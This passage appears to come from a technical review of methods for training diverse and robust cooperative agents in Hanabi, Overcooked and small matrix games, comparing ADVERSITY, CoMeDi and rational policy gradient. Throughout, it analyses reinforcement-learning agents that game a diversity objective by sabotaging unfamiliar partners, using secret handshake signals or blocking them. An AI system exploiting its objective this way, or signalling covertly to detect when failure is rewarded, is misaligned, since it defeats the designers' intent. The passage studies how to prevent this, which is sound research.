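The table also suggests a trade-off between novelty and consistency. The adversaries to Rank Bot agree almost perfectly with each other but are close to known agents. The first adversary to the off-belief agent is very unlike the other 15 agents in the matrix, averaging 3.3 with them and never scoring above 8.86. But another run of the same method is unlikely to reproduce it, which is Cui and colleagues' objection to accidental codes.

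They also argue that their adversaries are reasonable because the adversaries' scores fall gradually as partners become less similar. This argument fits the adversaries to Rank Bot, whose scores with other agents range from below 2 to above 24. It is harder to assess for an agent that scores badly with every other agent. Such an agent may follow a coherent convention that is very different from the others, or it may break down at the first unfamiliar move. Pairing it with slightly altered copies of itself would help show which.

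The adversaries to Clone Bot show the strongest evidence of a convention that is both new and repeatable. Their runs scored between 20 and 22 with each other but at most 16.45 with any other agent in the experiment. Cui and colleagues publish tables of these adversaries' moves but don't describe the convention in words.

### Limits of the experiment

The agents may look more incompatible than they are, because a team that loses its third life scores 0. An average of 2 could mean that a team scored 24 in one game out of 12 and lost all its lives in the others. The mixed teams typically lost about three lives per game, so most of the scores behind their low averages must be 0. Cui and colleagues do not report how many points these teams had earned before losing their third life, which would show whether the players cooperated for a while before failing.

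The experiments included no human players. The closest substitute was Clone Bot, an imitation of human play, and the adversaries scored poorly with it. The off-belief agent averaged 15.90 with Clone Bot. The adversary run that stayed compatible with the off-belief agent scored 14.23, and no other adversary averaged more than 10.62. But one imitation of human play cannot represent every human partner. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, agents from level 4 of off-belief learning averaged 19.70 with a bot built from human games but only 5.19 with another bot, Will-Hanabi.

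The experiment was small because the method takes a lot of compute. Training twelve adversaries with seven levels each required 84 policies, plus their belief models, and yielded only four kinds of partner. Cui and colleagues suggest that repeatedly training new adversaries to earlier ones could build a large pool, but they did not try this. They also tested only the two-player game, although Hanabi allows up to five players. With three or more, other players also see a hint given to one person, which allows conventions that cannot exist between two.

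### Later use

Cui and colleagues released their agents for use in coordination research, but later studies have tended to choose other test partners. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, cite ADVERSITY as one way to obtain a diverse set of agents. They chose to imitate people instead, arguing that human ways of playing matter in their own right, and trained their two-player partners on 101,096 human games. The main two-player comparison in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* uses one of those partners and the Will-Hanabi bot, but no adversaries.

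Sarkar and colleagues describe the Hanabi results as very strong and expect that their own method would not compete with ADVERSITY there. They base this judgement on the published results and did not replicate them. Repeating the whole experiment would require all four repulsers, and one may be hard to obtain. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) excluded an agent called CloneBot from its comparison of Hanabi agents because the agent's developers had not made the model public.

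## How can sabotage be discouraged when nothing is hidden?

ADVERSITY disguises the partner by reinterpreting what Hanabi players cannot see. In Overcooked, both cooks see the whole kitchen, so nothing can disguise a state that arises only in cross-play, such as a handshake plate left on the counter.

Sarkar and colleagues change self-play instead. Their method, CoMeDi ("Cross-play optimized, Mixed-play enforced Diversity"), has a new agent play with a copy of itself, starting from situations that mixed teams created. The ignored plate then also appears in games where the agent is rewarded for a high score.

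### The CoMeDi algorithm

CoMeDi trains conventions one at a time, starting with ordinary self-play, and earlier ones stay fixed. For each later convention πₙ, it repeats these steps until training converges:

1. Play πₙ with every earlier convention and select the one with which it scores highest, π*.
2. Collect self-play games, in which πₙ plays with itself.
3. Collect cross-play games, in which πₙ plays with π*.
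4. Collect mixed-play games, which combine the two policies as described below.
5. Estimate the average score in each set of games and adjust πₙ to reduce the loss

*L*(πₙ) = −*J*(πₙ, πₙ) + α *J*(πₙ, π*) − β *J*_M(πₙ, π*)

*J*_M is the average mixed-play score, and α and β are the weights of the cross-play and mixed-play terms. Setting β = 0 gives plain cross-play minimisation. The selection in step 1 repeats throughout training, so an agent that moves away from one old convention and towards another is still penalised.

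### Mixed-play

Each mixed-play game has two phases, and the switch between them comes at a random time. In the first phase, a coin flip decides for each player at each step whether πₙ or π* chooses the action. Training does not use these actions. In the second phase, πₙ acts for both players, and training treats the state at the switch as the start of a game. The agent gets no signal that the switch has happened.

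In the plate handshake, the first cook puts down a plate and the old convention, controlling the second cook, leaves it there. If the second phase then begins, copies of the new agent control both cooks, and every dish they deliver counts in the new agent's favour. A cook that gives up when it sees the plate still there loses all the dishes the two could still have made.

The next table adds mixed-play to the earlier invented scores, again with a cross-play weight of 0.5. The switch comes halfway through the game on average, so an honest team's mixed-play score is about half its self-play score. Suppose half of the mixed-play games switch after a failed handshake, and the saboteurs deliver nothing in those games. The last two columns give the loss with its sign reversed, so higher is better.

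| New team | Self-play | Cross-play | Mixed-play | Total, β = 0 | Total, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooks like the old team | 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| Divides the work in a new way | 5 | 2 | 2.4 | 4.0 | 6.4 |
| Cooks like the old team, with a handshake | 4.8 | 0 | 1.2 | 4.8 | 6.0 |

Without mixed-play, saboteurs who use the handshake score 0.8 more than the honest new team. Mixed-play, weighted by β, lowers the saboteurs' score by 1.2β relative to the honest team, so the honest team scores higher once β exceeds two thirds. With a smaller weight, sabotage would remain the best choice because failure in cross-play games is still rewarded.

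### Balance Beam

Sarkar and colleagues designed a small game, Balance Beam, to test whether mixed-play prevents handshakes. Two players start on random squares in a line of five. They move at the same time, one or two squares left or right, and may not stay where they are. After each move, the team loses a fifth of a point for every square between the players, or gains a point if they land on the same square. If a player steps off the line, the game ends and the team loses one point for each move not yet completed, including the current one.

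A game lasts two moves, so scores range from −2 to 2. Each player sees the result of the first move before making the second. A player can therefore recognise a stranger after the first move and sabotage the second.

Two hand-written agents stand in for human players. When several moves are equally good, one agent prefers the left and the other prefers the right. For example, players on squares 2 and 3 can meet on square 1 or square 4. Two left-biased players meet on 1 and two right-biased players meet on 4, but a mixed pair ends up three squares apart and loses 0.6 points.

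The first convention, trained by self-play, scored a perfect 2.0 with itself, 1.368 with the right-biased agent and 0.384 with the left-biased one. A useful second convention would therefore suit the left-biased agent. Sarkar and colleagues trained it with α = 0.3 and four different mixed-play weights:

| β | Self-play | Cross-play with first convention | Cross-play games with a step off the line | Perfect cross-play games | With left-biased agent | With right-biased agent |
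|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.616 | −0.392 | 16% | 0% | 1.128 | −0.656 |
| 0.25 | 1.808 | 0.096 | 0% | 0% | 1.272 | 0.096 |
| 0.5 | 2.000 | 0.200 | 0% | 0% | 1.384 | 0.128 |
| 1 | 1.904 | 0.632 | 0% | 24% | 1.232 | 0.160 |

At weight 0, a player stepped off the line in 16% of cross-play games. If these falls came on the second move, each lowered the score by at most two points, so they account for at most 0.32 of the 0.59-point difference in cross-play score between weights 0 and 0.5. The agent must also have lost points by moving to the wrong squares, and counting falls would not detect any sabotage of that kind.

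A weight of 0.25 stopped the falls, but the agent still played imperfectly with itself. At 0.5, it had a perfect self-play score and the best score with the left-biased agent. Its cross-play score of 0.2 is higher than the saboteur's, but some agreement between conventions is unavoidable without sabotage. From 12 of the 25 starting positions, the players can meet on only one square, so players following any two sensible conventions earn the first point together.

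At weight 1, 24% of cross-play games were perfect because the new agent moved exactly as the first convention would have. Sarkar and colleagues interpret this as overcorrection. The new agent probably copies the old convention because doing so makes mixed-play easy. If both policies choose the same actions, the coin flips have no effect and the second phase never starts from an awkward position.

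The experiment is a clear but very small demonstration. It has 25 starting positions, so 16% is four of them and 24% is six. Sarkar and colleagues report no variation between training runs.

### Less sabotage or more practice?

The agent trained without mixed-play did worse than the agent trained with β = 0.5 even on its own training objective, which is the self-play score minus α times the cross-play score. With α = 0.3, it scores 1.616 + 0.3 × 0.392, or about 1.73, while the β = 0.5 agent scores 2.000 − 0.3 × 0.200 = 1.94. Training without mixed-play therefore missed a better solution, and mixed-play seems to have helped the agent learn the game in addition to discouraging sabotage.

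Overcooked shows a similar effect. In the Coordination Ring kitchen, Sarkar and colleagues trained eight conventions with mixed-play and eight without. Their average self-play scores ranged from 4.92 to 5.99 with mixed-play and from 2.75 to 4.56 without it.

Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) found in *OvercookedV2* that practice from unusual states can help a great deal by itself. They trained ten agents separately by self-play, without rewarding them for being different, but started their games from states that pairs of different agents had reached.

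| Kitchen | Cross-play, ordinary self-play | Cross-play, with added starting states |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 96 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 138 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 59 | 140 |

Gessler and colleagues conclude that most failures between separately trained Overcooked agents come from unfamiliar states, not from incompatible conventions. Mixed-play also gives agents practice in unfamiliar states, so better scores after mixed-play, including a CoMeDi-trained agent's high scores with human players, are weak evidence that it has prevented sabotage. The falls in Balance Beam are more direct evidence.

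### Choosing the weights

Sarkar and colleagues recommend starting with the settings that work best for ordinary self-play, and then choosing the two weights in order:

1. Set β to 0 and look for the smallest α beyond which a further increase neither raises self-play scores nor lowers cross-play scores by much. If α is too high, training can become unstable because the two terms pull against each other.
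2. Raise β until the average score in the second phase of mixed-play is slightly less than half the self-play score. The agent can then carry on smoothly from almost any state that a mixed team leaves behind.

In the invented kitchen, the honest new team passes the second test with 2.4 out of 5, while the saboteurs fail it with 1.2 out of 4.8. Looking for visible signs of sabotage, such as stepping off the line, is a further check. In games like Blind Bandits, where handshakes are impossible, β can stay at 0.

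Sarkar and colleagues suggest defaults of α = 0.5 and β = 1, which gave reasonable but not always optimal policies. In Balance Beam, where α was 0.3, a β of 1 was too high.

### Free signals and long games

Mixed-play deters a handshake only if repeating it lowers the agents' score. Sarkar and colleagues acknowledge that agents can get around the method when signalling doesn't affect the score. Suppose each cook has a lamp that has no effect on the cooking, and copies of an agent flash a secret code at every step. When the second phase of mixed-play begins, the copies recognise each other within a step and start cooperating, so their score barely drops. A stranger never flashes the code, so the agent can sabotage the whole game with that partner.

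Sarkar and colleagues suggest that designers remove unnecessary signals or penalize some of them more than others. This is easy with a lamp but harder with movement, because a cook waiting for soup can step back and forth without hurting the team.

The coin flips also give an agent a way to recognize cross-play. In cross-play, the partner follows the old convention throughout, while in mixed-play it does so only when the coin selects that convention. If the two policies would act differently at ten of the partner's moves, the chance that the coin selects the old convention all ten times is 1 in 1,024. An agent that remembers seeing the old convention at all ten moves can therefore be fairly sure that it is in cross-play, where sabotage is rewarded. This is harder for the agents that Sarkar and colleagues trained, which have no memory, but a long cross-play game may still leave the kitchen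 in a state that mixed-play rarely produces.

*ROTATE* (Wang, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) provides indirect evidence that it matters which states self-play starts from. The method alternates between training an agent and generating new teammates for it. It also switches to self-play partway through a game, starting from states that the teammate and the agent reached in real cross-play. When Wang and colleagues used mixed-play states instead, the trained agent scored lower with unfamiliar teammates in five of six tasks. They suspect that good faith matters most in the states that cross-play reaches. However, they ran only three trials per task, and they measured the trained agent's scores, not how often its teammates sabotaged.

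An agent that always recognises its partner too late could still have a reason to sabotage. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues later found CoMeDi agents blocking their partners in Overcooked (*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, 2025).

### Which games suit each method

CoMeDi and ADVERSITY both make it harder for an agent to tell whether failure will pay, but they need different things from the game:

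| | ADVERSITY | CoMeDi |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden information | Needed, so that belief models can reinterpret the past | Not needed |
| Order of play | Players take turns and see every action | Players may also act at the same time |
| Simulator | Must be able to set up a game with a sampled hand | Only has to run ordinary games |
| Taking over mid-game | Memory must work for both the real and the fictitious game | Agents must be able to continue from a state that other policies created |
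| Cost of signals | Hints may be free, because the past is reinterpreted | Repeating a handshake must cost something |
| Accidental codes | Off-belief learning discourages them | Ordinary self-play can still produce them |

The last difference affects what the conventions can be used for. CoMeDi learns its first convention through ordinary self-play and keeps a self-play term when training later ones, so chance can still determine what a signal means. Cui and colleagues want good test partners to have the same set of conventions across runs, but nothing in CoMeDi ensures this.

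CoMeDi agents learn to recover from situations that they and an agent using an older convention have created together, which ADVERSITY's adversaries do not practice. But each CoMeDi agent recovers only with a copy of itself as its partner, so it does not learn to cooperate with the older convention.

Hidden information also complicates mixed-play. An agent with memory that takes over mid-game needs a useful record of what happened before, but it may be unable to interpret another policy's internal memory. Wang and colleagues solved this problem in a foraging game, where agents see only two squares in each direction, by using a shared belief model. The model estimates the full state from what an agent has seen. With it, their trained agent scored 0.89 on average, compared with 0.75 when each policy kept its own memory.

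Sarkar and colleagues recommend ADVERSITY for games like Hanabi, where the main task is to work out a hidden state from a partner's actions. They think CoMeDi is better when a team has to divide up work or commit to a plan, as in Overcooked, and they expect most robotics tasks and video games to be like this.

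## Can an adversarial teammate be kept rational?

ADVERSITY and CoMeDi are meant to prevent sabotage by making it harder for an agent to tell who its partner is. Lauffer and colleagues argue that this is not enough, because an agent can sabotage a game without knowing anything about its partner. They instead require the adversarial agent to be a best response to at least one possible partner, though it may fail badly with the agent under test. If such a teammate fails with the tested agent, the two are mismatched, and the tested agent could have done better by playing more like the partner that suits the teammate.

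### The rationality constraint

Let *O*ᵢ be the adversarial objective of agent *i*, for example to make another agent's score as low as possible. Lauffer and colleagues add one condition to it:

maximise *O*ᵢ(π₁, …, πₘ) over πᵢ, subject to πᵢ ∈ BR(π′₋ᵢ) for some π′₋ᵢ

Here *m* is the number of agents in training and BR(π′₋ᵢ) is the set of best responses to π′₋ᵢ. The partner π′₋ᵢ can be any policy, not only one of the agents in training.

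Their first example is a one-move game in which the tested agent picks a row and an attacker picks a column. Both receive the number in the chosen cell.

| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **B** | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Without the constraint, the attacker always plays E. The tested agent then gets −1 whatever it does, so it learns nothing. The constraint rules out E, which is not a best response to any partner because C and D never score below 0. The attacker now has to answer row A with column D, which is the best response to row B, so the tested agent can improve by playing B more often. In the only equilibrium, the tested agent plays each row half the time and earns 0.5 on average against either C or D.

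In a zero-sum game the constraint changes nothing, since lowering an opponent's score is already the best response to that opponent.

### Sabotage without a handshake

A second game separates sabotage from recognising the partner. The first player picks a row and the second simultaneously picks a column. The aim is to train two teams that follow different conventions.

| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
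| **A** | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| **B** | 0 | −1 | 1 |

The natural answer is one team that plays A and C and another that plays B and E. Column D is strictly dominated by C: it scores 0.1 less with row A and a full point less with row B. Plain cross-play minimisation can still prefer it. With *w* as the weight on cross-play, the two candidate solutions compare as follows:

| First team | Second team | Total self-play | Total cross-play | Self-play − *w* × cross-play |
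|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, C | B, E | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 2 |
| A, D | B, E | 0.9 + 1 = 1.9 | 0 − 1 = −1 | 1.9 + *w* |

Any weight above 0.1 favours D. At 0.25, the weight Lauffer and colleagues use in their experiments, the sabotaging solution scores 2.15 and the honest one scores 2.

Hiding the partner's identity cannot help here, because neither player sees anything before moving, so the player who chooses D already treats every partner alike. Even its own teammate loses a tenth of a point, but the player still chooses D because the objective gives more weight to the one point that the other team's player loses.

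Mixed-play can't be applied here either, because a one-move game has no later state from which self-play could continue. The first phase in the algorithm of Sarkar and colleagues always lasts at least one step, so the second phase would be empty. Suppose a modified version skipped the first phase and counted ordinary self-play as mixed-play. With β = 1, the 0.1 loss in self-play from switching from C to D would count twice, for a total of 2 × 0.1 = 0.2, while the average score of the two mixed teams would drop by 0.5. D would still win whenever α exceeded 0.4, and the recommended default is 0.5. Sabotage is therefore possible in this game even though handshakes are impossible, as they are in Blind Bandits.

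The rationality constraint rules out D. If the partner plays A with probability *p*, column C is worth *p*, D is worth 0.9*p* − (1 − *p*) and E is worth 1 − *p*. C beats D by 0.1*p* + (1 − *p*), which is at least 0.1, so D is never a best response. C is a best response when *p* is at least one half and E when *p* is at most one half, so the constraint allows both honest conventions.

### Where the constraint is too weak or too strict

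In longer games the constraint excludes much less, because a best response only has to be optimal in the situations it reaches with one particular partner. In the example of the two cooks with the plate handshake, suppose a copy of the first cook gives up unless it finds a plate in the odd place. A cook with that partner does best by putting the plate there. The plan to give up if the plate stays on the counter never lowers their score, because this partner always picks it up. So if the cooks otherwise work together as well as possible, the saboteur is a best response to its own copy and satisfies the constraint as written.

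This gap would close if the constraint required sensible play after every possible history, including those the chosen partner never produces, or if it limited π′₋ᵢ to partners that someone might plausibly meet. Lauffer and colleagues do neither, so any protection against handshakes must come from how they train their agents.

The constraint can also be too strict. In another of their games, row A scores 0.9, 0 and 1 with columns C, D and E, and row B scores 0, 0.9 and 1. Plain cross-play minimisation finds a team that plays A and C and a team that plays B and D. The constraint rules out both, because E scores 1 with either row. Ruling them out is right if the aim is to remove artificial differences. But people who have not noticed E might well settle on A and C, and an agent trained or tested only with rational partners would never meet them. Nor would it meet novices or people with small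 bad habits, whose play is seldom an exact best response to anybody.

### Rational policy gradient

Checking the constraint directly would mean searching through all possible partners. Rational policy gradient instead trains a partner for each constrained agent. The constrained agent is called a base agent and its partner a manipulator. The base agent learns only to score well with its manipulator and never earns anything by failing. The manipulator pursues the adversarial objective, but it can do so only by changing what the base agent learns:

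- **Base agent:** maximise *J*(πᵢ, πᴹ₋ᵢ) over πᵢ
- **Manipulator:** maximise *O*ᵢ(π₁, …, πₘ) over πᴹ₋ᵢ

*J* is the expected score, as before, and πᴹ₋ᵢ is the manipulator's policy. The manipulator does not appear in *O*ᵢ, which depends only on games between base agents. Its influence comes through the base agent's next update. With θ for the parameters of each policy and η₁ and η₂ for the learning rates, the two updates are

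θ′ᵢ = θᵢ + η₁ ∇_θᵢ *J*(θᵢ, θᴹ₋ᵢ)

θᴹ₋ᵢ ← θᴹ₋ᵢ + η₂ ∇_θᴹ₋ᵢ *O*ᵢ(θ′₁, …, θ′ₘ)

The second line evaluates the objective at θ′, the base agents' parameters after their next step. Each θ′ᵢ depends on how the manipulator played, so the manipulator can compute which change in its own play would move the base agent in the desired direction. This technique is called opponent shaping.

The game with the dominated column gives a simple case. Suppose the second team has settled on B and E, and the first team's row player on A. The first team's column player chooses C with probability *q* and otherwise E, and its manipulator plays row A with probability *p*. Together they score *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*), which has slope 2*p* − 1 in *q*. One update therefore gives

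*q*′ = *q* + η₁(2*p* − 1)

If η₁ is 0.1, *q* rises by 0.02 when *p* is 0.6 and by 0.04 when *p* is 0.7. The first team's self-play score is *q*′, and its column player scores 1 − *q*′ with the second team's row player. With a cross-play weight of 0.25, the objective is *q*′ − 0.25(1 − *q*′) plus a constant, so it rises by 1.25 for every unit of *q*′. The objective's slope with respect to *p* is therefore 1.25 × 2η₁ = 2.5η₁. Because this slope is positive, the manipulator plays A more often and the base agent learns C. Column D would raise the objective further, but it is not the best response to any mixture of rows.

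The full algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Copy the base agents.
2. Have each copy play with its manipulator and update the copy to score higher. Repeat this for a chosen number of lookahead steps.
3. Have the updated copies play with each other and measure the adversarial objectives.
4. Update each manipulator by differentiating through the copies' updates.
5. Update each real base agent once, using games with its manipulator.

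After training, only the base agents remain. Extra lookahead steps made learning more stable. In the first game above, the tested agent and the attacker can keep switching rows and columns in response to each other, but with enough lookahead the tested agent settled on an equal mixture.

### Partner-play

Base agents train with manipulators, but the objective measures how they do with each other. A manipulator could exploit this by leaving its base agent so unprepared for ordinary partners that it fails with all of them. To prevent that, Lauffer and colleagues add partner-play, a small number of training games with the other base agents. For an attacker facing a fixed agent ρ, the base agent's objective becomes

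(1 − ε) *J*(πᵢ, πᴹ₋ᵢ) + ε *J*(πᵢ, ρ)

Both terms are positive, so the attacker is also rewarded for doing well with the same agent that its manipulator is meant to make it fail with. The weight ε was 0.1 in Overcooked and Hanabi, 0.15 in a coin-collecting game called STORM, and 0 in the one-move games. Values between 0.05 and 0.1 worked best for finding different conventions, and values between 0.1 and 0.2 worked best for training robust agents. If ε is too large, the manipulator loses all its influence.

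Much of the protection against handshakes probably comes from partner-play. Like mixed-play, it gives agents a reason to keep cooperating in situations that only a mixed team produces. A cook that gives up beside an ignored plate in a partner-play game loses part of its reward, whereas the constraint alone would not penalise it.

### Overcooked

AD-RPG is the version of the method that looks for different conventions. Its manipulators maximise

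Σᵢ [ *J*(πᵢ, πᵢ) − (λ / (*m* − 1)) Σⱼ≠ᵢ *J*(πᵢ, πⱼ) ]

with two base agents and λ = 0.25. In Overcooked's Cramped Room, where two cooks share a very small kitchen, Lauffer and colleagues compared it with CoMeDi and with plain cross-play minimisation:

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| CoMeDi | 220 | 2 |
| Plain cross-play minimisation | 240 | 1.25 |
| AD-RPG | 240 | 240 |

Agents from the first two methods stood in front of the plate dispenser so that their partners could not finish any dishes. Judged by cross-play alone, this looks like incompatible conventions. AD-RPG found no incompatibility, and Lauffer and colleagues conclude that the room offers very little real diversity. Sarkar and colleagues had also judged that the room depends less on conventions than the Coordination Ring does.

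The gap of 238 points overstates what the constraint achieved. Partner-play rewarded the AD-RPG agents directly for scoring with each other, while the other two methods penalised their agents for doing so. The published results include no Overcooked run without partner-play, which would separate its effect from that of the constraint. Lauffer and colleagues also don't report the mixed-play weight they used for CoMeDi, which may have been too small to deter sabotage. The videos of blocked dispensers are better evidence than the scores, since they show that CoMeDi can fail in practice, at least with these settings.

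Another experiment in the same room complicates the conclusion about diversity. Lauffer and colleagues took an agent that scored 240 in self-play and trained attackers against it. A plain attacker blocked the plate dispenser, which revealed no weakness in the agent. A rational attacker exploited the fact that the agent always moved as if the two cooks would pass each other clockwise. The attacker moved counterclockwise, each cook waited for the other to move, and the score fell to 4.6. According to an earlier version of the paper, the search for a rational attacker succeeded in only two of five runs, with scores of 4.6 and 15.1.

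A low cross-play score in Cramped Room may reflect incompatible conventions rather than sabotage. Circling counterclockwise works well when both agents do it, so the room has at least two conventions for agents that cannot adapt. The AD-RPG agents, which scored 240, may have settled on the same direction or learned to cope with both.

### The penalty square

In STORM, two agents walk around a grid, see only a small area in front of them, and pick up red and green coins. When they meet and interact, the game draws one coin at random from each agent's collection, and both agents score 1 if the colours match. Collecting only red and collecting only green are therefore two conventions.

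After about 10,000 episodes, AD-RPG's manipulators had steered the two base agents towards different colours, and cross-play scores fell but never reached zero. Agents in mixed teams first picked up coins of opposite colours. Once the mismatch became apparent, they also picked up a matching coin and earned part of the reward. CoMeDi's cross-play score fell to zero, and its agents made no such attempt to adapt.

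A score of zero could come from two honest but rigid agents, so Lauffer and colleagues added an easy way to do harm. Both agents lost 0.1 points for every time step that either spent in the top-left square. CoMeDi agents learned to collect large negative scores in cross-play, which a clash over colours alone cannot explain. AD-RPG agents avoided the square both with copies of themselves and with each other. This experiment is the clearest evidence that mixed-play can fail to prevent sabotage. It also supports AD-RPG more directly than the Cramped Room scores do, although partner-play was also active here.

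### Rational attacks on trained agents

Lauffer and colleagues then used rational attackers to test agents from seven training methods. They chose a version of STORM in which agents cannot see their partner's position, so that they could not adapt to each other during a game. One attack minimises the tested agent's score. The other maximises regret, which is how much more a second agent scores with the attacker than the tested agent does. The second agent trains alongside the attacker, and its score shows how well a suitable partner could have done.

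Some of the tested agents had trained with adversarial partners. In adversarial training, the partner tries to minimise the learner's score, while in PAIRED it tries to maximise the learner's regret. The table gives each tested agent's average score.

| How the tested agent was trained | Score at end of training | Score-minimising attack | Regret attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
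| Plain cross-play minimisation | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| AD-RPG | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| Plain adversarial training | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Adversarial training with a manipulator | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Plain PAIRED | 0.13 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| PAIRED with a manipulator | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

Attackers without the rationality constraint reduced every agent's score to zero by collecting no coins, so robust and fragile agents looked the same. Adding the constraint makes it possible to distinguish them. The constraint also helps in training. Adversarial training with a manipulator yields an agent that scores at least 0.72 under either attack, while training without one yields an agent that scores zero.

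In this table, AD-RPG's agent scored 0.25 under the regret attack, hardly better than ordinary self-play, even though its training was meant to expose and repair such weaknesses. Lauffer and colleagues use AD-RPG both to find conventions and to make agents robust, but these results do not support using it for robustness in a game where agents cannot react to their partners.

The score-minimising attack is also weak. It left the self-play agent at 0.96, but the regret attack found a partner that brought the same agent down to 0.16. If that partner is rational, the score-minimising attack failed because its search missed both that partner and any worse one. An agent that survives a rational attack may therefore be robust, or the attack may have missed a large weakness.

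### Does the criticism apply to ADVERSITY?

Lauffer and colleagues write that ADVERSITY also chooses the dominated action, and that their experiments show both CoMeDi and ADVERSITY failing in larger games. The argument and the experiments hold up for CoMeDi, but neither holds up for ADVERSITY.

The experiments did not include ADVERSITY's belief step. The baseline called "adversarial diversity" is plain cross-play minimisation, and its description mentions no belief model or resampling of the hidden state or the partner. It is closer to self-play worst response, the baseline of Cui and colleagues, than to ADVERSITY. The full method could not have run in Overcooked or STORM because players in those games move at the same time.

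The one-move game is outside ADVERSITY's setting for the same reason. If the column player could see the row, as ADVERSITY requires, C would be better than D after row A with either partner, and a repulsion weight below one half would not change that.

A fairer test uses Hu and colleagues' adaptation for simultaneous games, so the row player moves first but the row stays hidden. A belief about the row then replaces the belief about hidden cards. Let the repulser be the team that plays B and E. In an ordinary training step, the column player assumes that the level below chose the row. In a repulsive step it assumes row B and the reward changes sign, so C earns 0 and D earns +1. At level 1, the assumed row is random. The row player learns to play A, so later levels assume A. With the weights that Cui and colleagues used, the two columns are worth:

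| Level | λ | Value of C | Value of D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.213 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.830 | 0.917 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.910 | 0.909 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.990 | 0.901 |
| 5–7 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.900 |

At level 2 the column player sabotages, as Lauffer and colleagues predict, so hiding the partner does not by itself remove the incentive. But the last three levels train without repulsion, and C scores more than D whatever row the player expects, so the dominated action disappears before training ends. This is a calculation for a tiny game with perfect learning, and a neural network might behave differently. Still, the criticism does not account for the safeguard of training the final agent for several levels with no reward for failure, a stage that CoMeDi lacks.

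### Noise, cost and small games

Rational policy gradient does not guarantee that its agents are rational. The base agent takes steps towards a best response, but it may not reach one, and the manipulator keeps changing during training. One could check by freezing the manipulator and training a new agent with it. If the new agent scored higher than the base agent, the base agent would not be a best response to that manipulator, though it could still be one to some other partner.

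The manipulator's update is also hard to estimate. It requires differentiating an update that is itself estimated from sampled games, so the result is noisy, and Lauffer and colleagues needed large batches to stabilise it. They used a simple actor-critic method because the clipping in PPO might interfere with these higher-order derivatives. They mention in the earlier version of the paper that poor settings could make a manipulator's policy collapse until it scored almost nothing. Plain cross-play minimisation took about twice as long as self-play, and adding manipulators tripled that time.

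The Hanabi experiments used three colours and three ranks, or four of each, which limits the score to 9 or 16 instead of 25. According to the project page, AD-RPG agents from separate runs scored about as well together as the best alternative, or better. But self-play with a high entropy bonus already produced compatible agents in these small games. Lauffer and colleagues suggest that the smaller deck may have made specialised strategies less likely, or that their policies lacked the memory to develop them. In the full game, the meaning of a hint often depends on earlier moves, which an agent without memory cannot take into account.

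## Which conventions does a set of partners need?

The size of a partner pool is limited because each partner takes time to train and to practise with. A learning agent gains nothing from a new partner if it already knows how to respond to that partner, even if the partner behaves very differently from the others.

### Partners that share a best response

In one version of the dinner game, B picks a restaurant at random with fixed probabilities. The table shows A's average score with four such partners.

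| How often B goes to Luigi's | A always goes to Luigi's | A always goes to Fabio's |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The best response to any of the first three partners is to go to Luigi's. An agent that trains only with them learns to go there every time and averages 0.1 with the fourth partner. It would have learned both responses by training with just the first and fourth partners.

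Rahman, Fosong and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Teammates for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents via Best-Response Diversity*, call differences like those among the first three partners superficial. Their method, BRDiv, trains *K* partners, each together with its own response policy. If *C*ᵢⱼ is the score of partner *i* with the response trained for partner *j*, training maximises

Σᵢ *C*ᵢᵢ + Σᵢ≠ⱼ (*C*ᵢᵢ − *C*ᵢⱼ) + Σᵢ≠ⱼ (*C*ᵢᵢ − *C*ⱼᵢ)

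The first sum rewards partners for scoring well with their own responses, and the other two reward mismatched pairs for scoring badly. In the dinner game, the 100% and 80% partners get 1.8 for the first sum and 0 for the other two. The 100% and 10% partners get 1.9 + 1.8 + 1.8 = 5.5.

Rahman and colleagues tested BRDiv in three games. In Cooperative Reaching, two agents score by meeting at a corner of a small grid. In Level-Based Foraging, they have to collect three objects together, so they must agree on one of six possible orders. In Simple Cooking, two chefs prepare a dish of tomatoes and carrots. In the first two games, agents trained with BRDiv's partners did better overall with unfamiliar partners than agents trained with statistically diverse or independently trained partners. The higher a pool of partners scored on BRDiv's measure, the better the agent trained with it tended to do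 with hand-written partners (correlations of 0.77 and 0.80).

In Simple Cooking, agents trained with Trajectory Diversity partners did better than those trained with BRDiv partners when the test partners could do only part of the job. BRDiv's teams finished the dish in 17 to 20 steps, while three of the Trajectory Diversity pools took between 53 and 233. Partners in the slower pools sometimes stopped working, so agents that trained with them were better prepared to finish alone. BRDiv rewards every partner for playing well, so its partners lack the variety in skill that Fictitious Co-Play gets from old checkpoints.

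### Coverage sets

Rahman, Cui and Stone (2023), in *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents*, ask which responses an agent would need to be ready for anyone. A set of policies is a coverage set if, for every possible partner ρ, it contains some π with

*J*(π, ρ) = max *J*(π′, ρ), with π′ chosen from all policies

The set of all policies meets this condition trivially. A minimum coverage set is one that would stop being a coverage set if it lost any member. In the dinner game, "always Luigi's" and "always Fabio's" form such a set, even though B could choose between the restaurants with any of infinitely many probabilities. A training pool then needs only one partner for each response in the set.

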